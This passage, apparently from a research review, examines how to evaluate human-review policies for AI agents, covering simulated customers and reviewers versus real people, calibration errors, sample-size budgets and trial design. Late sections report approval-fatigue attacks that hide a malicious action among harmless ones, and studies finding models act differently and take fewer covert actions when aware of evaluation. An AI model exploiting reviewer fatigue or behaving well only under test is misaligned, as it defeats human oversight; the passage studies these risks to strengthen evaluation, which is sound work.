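When a plan was wrong, the model left the correcting fact out of 7% of its replies, while people left it out of 43% of theirs, often saying only that the plan was wrong. In the refund example, one clerk writes "no" and another writes "the rate is 20%, and deduct the £6 already paid". An evaluator who simulates the second clerk may overestimate what the first achieves.

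The difference hardly affected the final plans in this study. The last plan was unworkable in 6 of 79 sessions with people and 4 of 66 with the simulated user. Tang and colleagues attribute the simulated user's slightly better result to its fuller replies, but counts this small can easily differ this much by chance. If the agent had been allowed only one revision, a bare "no" might have done more harm.

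The study compares how people and models reject bad work once they know it is bad. It doesn't test whether people notice errors, because the software told participants whether each plan was right.

### Three kinds of agreement

A simulator can match real people on individual actions, on an agent's average score, or on the ranking of several agents or policies. A match on one doesn't guarantee a match on the others.

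Agreement between a simulated user and the specific person it imitates is the hardest to achieve. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. A language model then repeated the tasks as each participant's "digital twin", using a description of their background, habits and personality. The twins agreed well with the participants on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product.

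Neither figure is easy to interpret. If about 82% of the participants bought something, a twin that always bought would also score 0.9. With so many products on sale, the same person might well choose a different one on a second visit. The study has no repeat visits to show how often that happens.

Many evaluations average over many customers, so they don't need simulated users to match real people on each action. The decision being made determines whether they need the right score or only the right ranking of agents. Here are made-up success rates for two agents.

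| | Real customers | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 64% | 78% | 60% |
| Agent B | 58% | 70% | 62% |
| Average | 61% | 74% | 61% |

Simulator X is 13 points too high on average but ranks the agents correctly. Simulator Y has exactly the right average but would lead the shop to buy the worse agent. But a shop that deploys any agent with at least 70% success would wrongly deploy both if it relied on X.

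For oversight policies, the ranking alone is often not enough, because the shop also needs to know the size of a gain to decide whether it justifies the reviews. In a study by Tang and colleagues, the simulation gave the correct direction of an effect but a different size. They compared sessions in which the agent had to ask for the missing facts with a condition in which it received them all at the start. Having to ask raised the share of unworkable first plans from 6.3% to 32.9% with human operators and from 3.0% to 48.5% with the simulated one. In percentage points, the increase was about 70% larger in the simulation.

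### Agent scores on the same retail tasks

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how the simulated customer affects an agent's score on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service simulation described earlier. They first kept the agent, GPT-4o, fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of the 115 tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking gave results in between. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the true gap between the lowest and highest could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. Still, a developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake the effect of the switch for an improvement in the agent.

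They then recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 selected tasks with the same agent. To select the tasks, the researchers had run each one five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from no successes in five runs to five. They measured the fit between simulated and real customers with a version of the expected calibration error:

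ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. A value of 0 means the agent did equally well with simulated users and real people at every level.

For participants in the United States, more than half of the 15.1-point error came from two difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

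Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would probably have appeared if the researchers had rerun them with the same simulator instead of people. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing in all five runs and being counted as one the agent never solves, so some of these tasks would presumably have succeeded on a rerun. This can't explain the gap on tasks that scored 60%, because the agent averaged about 68% over all retail tasks, so those scores would be more likely to go up on a rerun than down.

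The errors at different levels partly cancel out. Averaged over the six levels, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulated customer and 45.2% with the American participants. For speakers of Standard American English, the average was 50.6%, but the calibration error was still 11.7. An evaluator who compared only the averages would have concluded that the simulator was nearly perfect for this group.

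### Dialect and country

The fit was worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with a calibration error of 20.3. The agent succeeded with them only 39.4% of the time, and the difference from the other American participants remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because the same simulator stood in for everybody, much of the worse fit reflects the agent's lower success rate with this group. The study can't separate the effects of dialect and race, because all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were White.

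The comparison between countries is less certain. Among people aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English. Each group had about 40 people, or roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level. Because the measure adds up absolute gaps, chance differences don't cancel out, and even a perfect simulator would have an error of about 5 points in a group of this size. The differences in the agent's success between countries were not statistically significant.

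Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. The most common cause of the failures with people was the customer, at 62%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore work on the agent's own mistakes and overlook its trouble with customers who misunderstand it or leave something out. But the participants were acting out written instructions, and some of their errors may be misreadings of those instructions, which a real customer wouldn't make.

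### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study at Carnegie Mellon University, also covers airline tasks. It compares 451 people in the United States with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people each did every task, so the results also show how much people differ from one another.

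To compare behavior, the researchers counted such things as polite phrases, very short messages, order numbers and expressions of doubt. If M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one, the similarity is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the two are equal. For example, people used a polite phrase in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%, a similarity of about 48. The researchers averaged these similarities in four groups: how users write, how they release information, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. They combined the four with a calibration score and a score for agreement in ratings, and called the average of all six the User-Sim Index. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

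The simulators were generally wordier, politer and more helpful than people. In people's conversations, 29% of turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one example, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person answered the agent's request for details with a name and a zip code, gave more only when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences that anticipated the agent's next question, and finished in three turns. In another example, the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking. The person repeated "wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and suggested that the agent carry on with something else.

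The evidence that simulators react more mildly to errors is weaker than the evidence on style. The researchers counted angry or accusing words in all turns, including those where the agent had done nothing wrong, and they chose the conversations above as illustrations. The index also compares averages, so a simulator that gave every customer the same average manner could score well on it, even though real customers range from curt to chatty.

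GPT-5.2 succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real people and on more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". That is plausible, since a customer who supplies every detail leaves less for the agent to find out, but the experiment didn't test the effect of cooperation separately. But the agent did worse with four models that their developers had specially trained to imitate people than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues think this was because these models were bad at following the task instructions.

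A simulator that resembles people more closely does not necessarily predict an agent's success rate better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the overall index, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between the groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored much higher on the index, at 73.5, but had an error of 17.2 points. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent will succeed should therefore choose a simulator by its calibration rather than its overall index.

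### Ratings of the same conversations

Participants and simulators also answered the same questionnaire about the agent. GPT-5.1, the simulator the researchers examined most closely, rated the agent's manner much more favorably than people did. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also higher, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. But it rated the agent slightly lower than people did on whether it had completed the task, by 0.15 points.

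Language models aren't always this generous. The digital twins in the Rufus study tended to report less satisfaction than the people they imitated.

Human ratings are also imperfect. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the check, which can reject reasonable alternatives. But customers can't see the database, so they may leave satisfied even after the agent has changed the wrong order.

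### Adjusting the simulator

Because politeness was an obvious difference between simulated and real users, Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated customer to be less polite. The fit improved by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but worsened by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city improved the fit for India by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and city worsened it for Kenya by 8.6. Some of these changes may be noise, because there were only 18 tasks and they were sorted into new difficulty levels each time.

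Zhou and colleagues had no more success with a detailed prompt based on their own findings. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But the share of turns expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for real people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

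Tang and colleagues built a second simulated operator from recordings of their participants. At each turn, a program randomly chooses how to react and how much to reveal, using rates from the human sessions, and a language model then words the reply. After a wrong plan, this operator withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies, close to the 43% for people. Across 11 measures of how operators reply, it differed from people about half as much on average as the prompted model did. Some of this similarity is expected, because the test included replies from the people whose behavior had set the rates.

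The final plan was optimal in 81.5% of cases with people, 83.3% with the prompted operator and 77.3% with the fitted one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so it remains unclear whether fitting the replies to be more humanlike brings the results closer to those with people.

### Gaps that simulated reviewers might share

This paragraph is inference. Customers in the τ-bench studies could refuse or correct changes to their own orders and bookings, but their task was to get their requests done, not to check the agent's work as a company reviewer would.

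Excess cooperation seems the gap most likely to carry over to simulated reviewers, and the operators who explained their rejections so fully are some evidence for this. If a clerk rejects a wrong refund and the agent has to try again, the result depends on what the clerk tells it. An explanation matters less if the clerk changes £24 to £10 directly. A simulated reviewer who always explains would therefore make policies based on rejection look better than they are, which could change the ranking of policies as well as their scores.

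Simulated reviewers, like simulated users, could also vary too little. Suppose half of all clerks catch 90% of wrong refunds and the other half catch 50%. A simulated clerk who catches 70% matches the average, but a shop with one clerk will get either 90% or 50%. Running the simulation another thousand times would narrow the interval around 70% without showing that the shop's clerk might catch only 50%.

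A simulated reviewer may also be better at the job than the person it represents. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked 2,452 volunteers to judge whether short texts were written by a person or an AI, with hints from a language model on what to look for. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A language model simulating a volunteer was right 76.4% of the time, apparently because it couldn't avoid using what it had learned about AI writing. A model asked to simulate an average clerk may likewise spot wrong refunds that an average clerk would miss.

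In the same study, Shu and colleagues trained two models to write hints that help people decide correctly, one on the volunteers' decisions and the other on the simulated ones. In a new experiment, people were right an estimated 63.7% of the time with the first model's hints and 55.1% with the second's. Developers who tune an agent's approval requests on simulated reviewers could likewise lose some of the benefit of tuning on real ones.

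For other gaps between simulated and real users, even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. GPT-5.1 rates the agent's manner highly, which might make it approve too much as a reviewer, but it also judges task completion more strictly, which could make it approve too little. Dialect should matter little when a reviewer clicks "approve" or "reject", and more when the reviewer types instructions to the agent.

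### Where simulators are useful

The 31 simulators in the Carnegie Mellon study held more than 15,000 conversations, while the 451 participants held 495. Sun and colleagues point out that a conventional user study takes weeks to plan, run and analyze, while companies may change their assistants weekly or even daily.

A simulated customer can also repeat a case without remembering it, so an evaluator can change the review threshold, keep everything else fixed and run the case again. A real person who has already seen the £24 refund go wrong will look out for it. Simulators are therefore well suited to finding crashes and loops, and to narrowing fifty candidate policies down to a few.

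It is still unclear how far to trust the resulting ranking. In both τ-bench studies, people dealt with only one agent, so neither study can show whether simulated customers rank agents as people would. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order of five simulators stayed almost the same, but this test ranked simulators rather than agents and involved no new participants. Researchers have checked only one ranking of methods against human reviewers, in the robot experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, and that ranking depended on which simulated reviewer they used. Zhou and colleagues recommend making the broad comparison with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain and reporting whether the ranking holds.

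## Cost, fidelity and validation across the cases

A shop with 20 candidate review policies can't try them all on its clerks, so it has to decide which cheaper evidence to trust. Robotics researchers face a similar choice. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging a robot's behavior and found that judgments that cost less, arrive earlier in a run or are available more often tend to be weaker guides to whether the robot did its task.

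The table compares the methods for 20 policies, 300 tasks and three runs of each task, using the interventions and reviewers from the experiments described so far. A clerk could replace the model in any method that runs the agent.

| Method | Executions | Interventions allowed | Source of the reviewer's decisions | Main assumption | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved runs | 900 | Only after the agent has finished | An assumed success rate | Review doesn't change the run | Which finished cases should go to a reviewer? |
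| Full live runs | 18,000 | Several per run | A program or model | The tasks and the reviewer resemble the real ones | How much does the policy raise success? |
| Restored runs | 900, plus continuations | One per run | A model | The restored state matches the original | What did this correction change? |
| Randomised review | 2,280 in the Retail experiment, for any number of policies | Several per run, assigned by chance | A model | For policy gains, the formula for the effects is right | Which calls benefit from review? |
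| Human study | One session per person and case | Whatever the software permits | People | The participants resemble the real reviewers | How often do people miss errors or spoil good work? |

### A budget for 20 policies

If none of the 20 policies can affect the agent's run, the shop needs 300 × 3 = 900 executions and can score every policy on them. If the policies can change the run, each one needs its own executions, for a total of 20 × 300 × 3 = 18,000. Measuring the agent alone adds 900, unless "never review" is one of the 20 policies.

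Claude Sonnet 5 averaged $0.92 a run on the clinical audits. At that rate, 900 runs cost about $830 and 18,000 cost about $16,600. Using people would cost far more, since 18,000 runs would take 1,500 hours if a clerk spent five minutes on each.

The shop can rule out some policies before it runs anything live, because a reviewer can only rescue runs that the policy sends to review. The share of saved runs that failed and would have triggered a review is therefore an upper limit on the policy gain. Suppose 180 of the 900 saved runs failed, and a policy would have triggered a review in only 27 of those. Even with a perfect reviewer and an agent that recovers every time, the estimated gain can't exceed 27/900, or 3 percentage points. If the shop needs a gain of 5 points to justify the cost of the reviews, it can drop this policy without testing it live.

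The remaining policies share the early part of each run, so the software can restore the state at the reviewer's first change and run only the rest. Suppose each policy leads to a change in 30% of runs, on average halfway through. The 20 policies then need 0.3 × 18,000 = 5,400 continuations, which take as much work as 2,700 full runs. Adding the original 900 runs brings the total to the equivalent of 3,600 full runs, instead of 18,000. This saves more of the agent's work than the reviewer's, because the reviewer must still judge proposals in the saved part of each run and the policy must stay active in each continuation.

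Sharing the beginnings also removes noise. If the reviewer changes nothing in a run, the run's outcome is the same with and without the policy, whereas two separate runs of the task might end differently by chance. Canale and Soulis needed a placebo because they had selected runs that failed reliably. An evaluator who uses all 900 runs, whatever their outcome, can instead compare each continuation with the recorded ending, which is a fair sample of what the agent does alone.

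Early elimination also saves live runs, because the shop gives every policy a short test and spends the rest of the budget on the ones that did best.

| Stage | Policies | New runs per policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 600 | 3,000 |

The five finalists end up with the full 900 runs each, and the total is 7,000. The first stage may eliminate a good policy by chance. With 100 runs each, a policy with a true success rate of 80% will look worse than one with a true rate of 75% in about one comparison in five. Keeping half the policies rather than the top two or three reduces this risk. The winner also needs a test on new tasks, as the clinical thresholds did, because it won partly by luck.

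The two savings combine. If 30% of the 7,000 runs need a continuation from halfway, the continuations amount to 1,050 full runs. Adding the original 900 gives 1,950 full runs instead of 18,000. The 30% is an assumption, and a policy that intervenes in most runs would save much less.

Studies of failed runs also have to find the failures, which can take many runs. Canale and Soulis began with 792 first attempts at their tasks and ended with 62 failures stable enough to use. They estimate that detecting a 5-point difference between two models would take about 337 such failures. At the same rate, that would require about 4,300 first attempts, before any diagnosis or continuation. Their existing study used 66,074 model calls.

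### How many tasks a five-point difference takes

The budget above says nothing about whether 900 runs are enough. Suppose one policy succeeds 75% of the time and another 80%. If the shop tests them on separate sets of tasks, the number of tasks it needs for each policy is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ = 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The squared sum is about 7.85, so

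n = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090.

Running both policies on the same tasks usually takes fewer. Only tasks with different outcomes under the two policies provide information about which is better. If q is the share of such tasks and δ is the difference in success rates, then approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (q − δ²) / δ².

If 10% of tasks go from failure to success and 5% go from success to failure, q is 0.15 and δ is 0.05. The result is 7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460 tasks. Each task needs two runs, so the total is about 920 runs instead of 2,180.

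The 15% is optimistic for an erratic agent. By the earlier estimate for Qwen on HotPotQA, just rerunning the agent changes about 22 outcomes per hundred, so q is 0.22 and the requirement rises to about 680 tasks. If the two runs' outcomes were independent, q would be 0.35 and the formula would again give about 1,090 tasks, so pairing would save nothing. Shared beginnings help because they keep q close to the share of outcomes that the reviewer's changes affected.

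Chatrath and colleagues insist that repeated runs of a case don't count as new cases, and that cases from the same patient or customer should be grouped in the analysis. With 300 tasks, q = 0.15 and one run per policy and task, a paired comparison can detect a difference as small as about 6.2 points. Three runs per task lower that minimum to 3.6 points if all the changed outcomes are random noise, but barely change it if the policy reliably helps on some tasks and harms on others. The shop's 900 runs per policy might therefore miss a 5-point difference.

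Testing many policies also increases the number of paired tasks needed. If the shop compares all 20 with "never review" and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive, the simplest correction is to test each at the 0.25% level, which raises the number from 460 to about 880. This is another reason to drop weak policies before the final test.

### What each experiment has validated

A large sample makes an estimate precise, but the estimate still describes only the reviewer, agent and tasks in the experiment. An evaluator who wants to apply it elsewhere has to check separately whether each of these is similar enough in the new setting.

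| What needs validation | Cases that tested it | Cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's decisions | *Plan-Then-Execute* observed people who edited plans and checked actions | Chatrath and colleagues assumed a success rate, and Turan assumed a fatigue curve. Canale and Soulis and Sawarni and colleagues used models and did not compare them with people |
| The agent's response to correction | Vasudev and colleagues, Canale and Soulis and Sawarni and colleagues let the agent continue afterwards | Chatrath and colleagues reviewed finished work, and Turan ran no agent after the review |
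| The restored environment | Canale and Soulis matched every tool result to the recording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared restored runs with originals | Neither restored a working company's systems |
| The task sample | Chatrath and colleagues tested new patients, but with the same questions | None compared its tasks with a real workload |
| The ranking of policies in real use | Sawarni and colleagues checked nine estimated gains against live simulation. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared one ranking of robot training methods with results from four people | None checked a ranking of policies for language-model agents in real use |

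Success on one row doesn't guarantee success on the next. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* made real decisions, but the study covered only six tasks and used an old agent. The agents in ReplayRCA did respond to corrections, but the software had removed any explanation from those corrections, so we can't use the results to predict how an agent would react to a clerk who types "the rate is 20%, and deduct the £6". Even the agent's response needs a separate test for each form of correction.

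The 62 failed runs in ReplayRCA are a narrow sample. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of them, and all 62 came from two of the three task families, because the third, on damaged stock, was too easy to yield any usable failures. The average repair was +73.5 points for runs that lacked both an e-mail and a refund, but only +13.4 for runs with three or more kinds of error. The published averages are therefore far too high for a shop whose agent mostly fails with three or more kinds of error at once.

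In Vasudev and colleagues' ALFWorld pilot, undoing the agent's action brought the largest gain, but over all 202 tasks, adding a warning did best. A developer who used the pilot to choose between the two would have picked the one that gained less in the full evaluation, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The paper's text also gives the pilot's 4.7-point gain for undoing as the full-evaluation result, but its table shows a gain of at most 2.1 points.

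### Rare severe failures

These samples are too small to show that severe failures are rare enough. If n independent runs contain no severe failure, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, or one in 300 for 900 runs. If the shop's 900 runs are three attempts at each of 300 tasks, and attempts at the same task usually end alike, the bound for new tasks is closer to one in 100. A shop with 100,000 refund requests a year would want a tighter bound.

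Measuring an improvement is harder still. If the agent makes a severe mistake in one run in 1,000 and a policy halves this rate, detecting the change on separate tasks with 80% power takes about 47,000 runs per policy. The practical alternative is to write cases that make the agent likely to attempt the severe action and measure how often the reviewer stops it. An evaluator can then multiply the share the reviewer fails to stop by an estimate of how often such cases occur in real use. That estimate is the weak point of the calculation, but it is explicit.

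A success rate also counts all failures equally. Suppose two policies both succeed in 95% of runs, and every failure costs the shop £10, except that under the second policy one run in 1,000 costs £5,000. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional limit on losses. The limit can apply, for example, to the average loss in the worst 1% of runs (the conditional value at risk), which is £10 for the first policy and £509 for the second. But with 900 runs, the worst 1% is only nine runs, and there is a 41% chance that no run under the second policy includes a £5,000 loss.

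### Repeated interventions and shared models

Each run has one intervention in ReplayRCA but interventions on about half of all proposals in the Retail experiment, so the results are hard to combine.

Some evidence suggests that repeated interruptions add to the harm. Vasudev and colleagues interrupted Qwen at random steps on HotPotQA. Its success rate fell from 57.0% without interruptions to 48.3% with interruptions at 20% of steps and 41.7% at half of them. These interruptions didn't give the agent a better action, so the trend may not apply to a clerk who corrects the refund. The live checks by Sawarni and colleagues didn't include a policy of reviewing everything, which would produce the most repeated reviews.

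In experiments with model reviewers, the reviewer may also miss more errors when it is built on the same model as the agent, because whatever led the agent to make an error can lead the reviewer to accept it. Suppose the agent applies the outdated compensation policy in 5% of cases. A reviewer built on another model that misses 20% of these errors would leave 1% of all cases wrong. One built on the agent's own model might miss 60% of them, which would leave 3% of all cases wrong.

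Three of the five supervisors in ReplayRCA used a model that had also produced some of the failed runs. In 41 of 62 cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash supervised a failed run by the same model, and it still came second overall. This suggests a shared model doesn't make supervision useless, but the supervisor reasoned at maximum effort while the agent had its extended reasoning switched off. Canale and Soulis don't report separate scores for runs by a supervisor's own model.

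A direct test would use two models, A and B, in both roles. Write c_AB for the share of model A's mistakes that reviewer B catches. The cost of sharing a model is then

(c_AB + c_BA)/2 − (c_AA + c_BB)/2.

Each model appears equally often as agent and as reviewer in each half of the formula, so one model being a better reviewer doesn't distort the result. Both reviewers have to see the same proposals.

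### Trust over weeks

Nearly all of the experiments treat each case as if the reviewer had reviewed nothing before it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes why this matters for agents on the market. It reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve them without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue.

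Turan simulated an attack of this kind with the fatigue equation described earlier and a capacity of 25 reviews. The attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that sends 88% of harmless actions to review, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of approval. Under a policy that sends 26%, the reviewer does not tire until there are about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 the attack succeeds 80% of the time under this policy too. The simulation shows how a policy's review burden could become a security weakness, but the size of the effect comes from the assumed fatigue curve.

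Trust might also grow for good reasons, as a clerk learns which proposals the agent usually gets right. To help distinguish this from inattention, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people take longer over more complex operations, as a careful reviewer presumably would. They also suggest checking whether the agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show more signs of fatigue. Both checks need weeks of records, and neither replaces testing reviewers with planted errors.

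### Agents that recognise a test

All of these estimates would be inaccurate if agents behaved differently in tests than in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

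Recognizing a test matters only if it changes a model's behavior. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that it can. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware of being evaluated, and more when they were less aware. Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and neither measured how an agent responds to a reviewer.

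In ReplayRCA, the agents were told in their instructions that software would check their work against company policy and the exact final state of the systems. An agent in a real shop might not be told this and might take less care. Running the tasks without that sentence would be an easy first test, but Canale and Soulis didn't do it.

If an agent is more careful in tests than in real use, this would distort the measured policy gain as well as the success rate. For example, an agent might fail on 15% of tasks in a test and 25% in real use, with a reviewer who rescues half of the failures and spoils 5% of the successes. By the formula from the critic experiment, the gain is 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.85 × 0.05, or about 3 points, in the test and 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.05, or about 9 points, in real use, so the test would undervalue the reviewer. A test could also overvalue the reviewer, if the agent accepts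 corrections there but works around them in real use. Review in real use may narrow the gap between the two settings, since rejected calls give the agent good evidence that someone is checking.

### Recorded drives and interactive simulation

Self-driving car researchers encountered the difference between saved and live runs years before researchers working on language-model agents did. The easy way to test driving software is to run it on a recording of a human driver and measure how closely its choices match the driver's. The recording continues unchanged regardless of the software's choices. In an interactive simulation, those choices move the car, so a small error can put it somewhere the human never drove.

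In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared models' error on recorded drives with how well they drove. The two did not necessarily correlate, and models with the same error could drive very differently. Choosing the recordings and the error measure carefully could improve the correlation considerably.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) later compared planners, the programs that decide a car's path, in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Two of the planners ranked in opposite order on recordings and in interactive simulation. One learned to predict the human driver's path and scored 86 out of 100 on recordings but about 50 in simulation. The other, based mainly on simple driving rules, scored 42 on recordings and over 90 in simulation. A developer who relied on the recordings would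 have rejected the planner that drove much better in simulation.

A driving planner acts all the time, so its car leaves the recorded path almost at once. But a review policy that seldom intervenes leaves most saved runs intact, so the driving precedent applies most to policies that intervene early or often.

Interactive simulation can be wrong too. Wan and colleagues say that a model-generated video of what a robot would do should end in the same success or failure as the real attempt, even if it gets smaller details wrong. Otherwise a robot can succeed in the video and fail at the real task. Likewise, a refund agent's run with a simulated clerk and customer should end as it would have with real ones.

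### A trial of the predictions

The separate trials that Sawarni and colleagues recommend for promising kinds of call could also test the methods themselves. Evaluators would use each method to predict how several policies will perform, then check the predictions in a trial with real reviewers.

The shop might choose four policies: review of large refunds only, of all refunds, of refunds that follow an earlier error, and of every action. The set should include some policies that the methods rank differently, since a trial can't show which method is better if their predictions agree. Each method would get the same budget, say 2,000 full runs. The researchers would use each method to predict every policy's expected gain over no review, with an interval, as well as its number of reviews and its rank. Saved runs alone can't provide an estimate of the gain for these policies, but they can provide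 an upper limit. The researchers would publish all the predictions before the first clerk begins, and record the exact version of the agent. If the model's provider changed the agent during the trial, they would have to redo the predictions.

For the trial, researchers would take past customer requests that no method has used and run them in an isolated copy of the shop's software. Because a wrong refund there costs nobody anything, they could also include a group of runs without review. Ideally, people would play the customers, since simulated customers are known to differ from real ones. The researchers should randomly assign each clerk to one policy for several weeks, because if clerks switched policies from case to case, fatigue from one policy would affect the results of another.

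This makes the trial larger, because clerks differ. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per clerk and ρ is the correlation between results from the same clerk. If each clerk handles 100 cases and ρ is 0.05, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 2,750 paired cases instead of 460, or 28 clerks per policy. Testing four policies would take 112 clerks and, at five minutes a case, about 930 hours of their time. Comparing two reviewed policies would take more clerks, since clerks vary under both. Testing all 20 policies would take 560 clerks, so the early selection has to rely on cheaper methods.

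Independent assessors who don't know the policy would judge whether each case ended correctly. Some cases would contain planted errors to measure how reviewers' attention changes between the first week and the last.

The researchers could score each method on the average error of its predicted gains, how often its intervals contain the result, and the loss from choosing the policy it ranks first. If that policy gains 4 points in the trial and the best policy gains 6, the loss is 2 points. With four policies, a correct ranking alone is weak evidence, because a random order would be right one time in 24. The trial would have to cover several agents and kinds of work to show that a method ranks policies reliably.

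When a prediction fails, the recordings can help researchers find out why. Suppose a simulation predicted a gain of 8 points and the clerks achieved 3. The researchers could show the simulated reviewer the same proposals that the clerks saw. If it catches 90% of the wrong refunds and the clerks caught 60%, the simulated reviewer is too good. If the two make similar decisions, the researchers could restore the runs, apply the clerks' corrections and let the agent continue. A success rate well above the one in the trial would point to a fault in the restored environment or the simulated customer. If the success rates match too, the remaining likely cause is the task sample, which the researchers could check by repeating the original prediction on the trial's requests.
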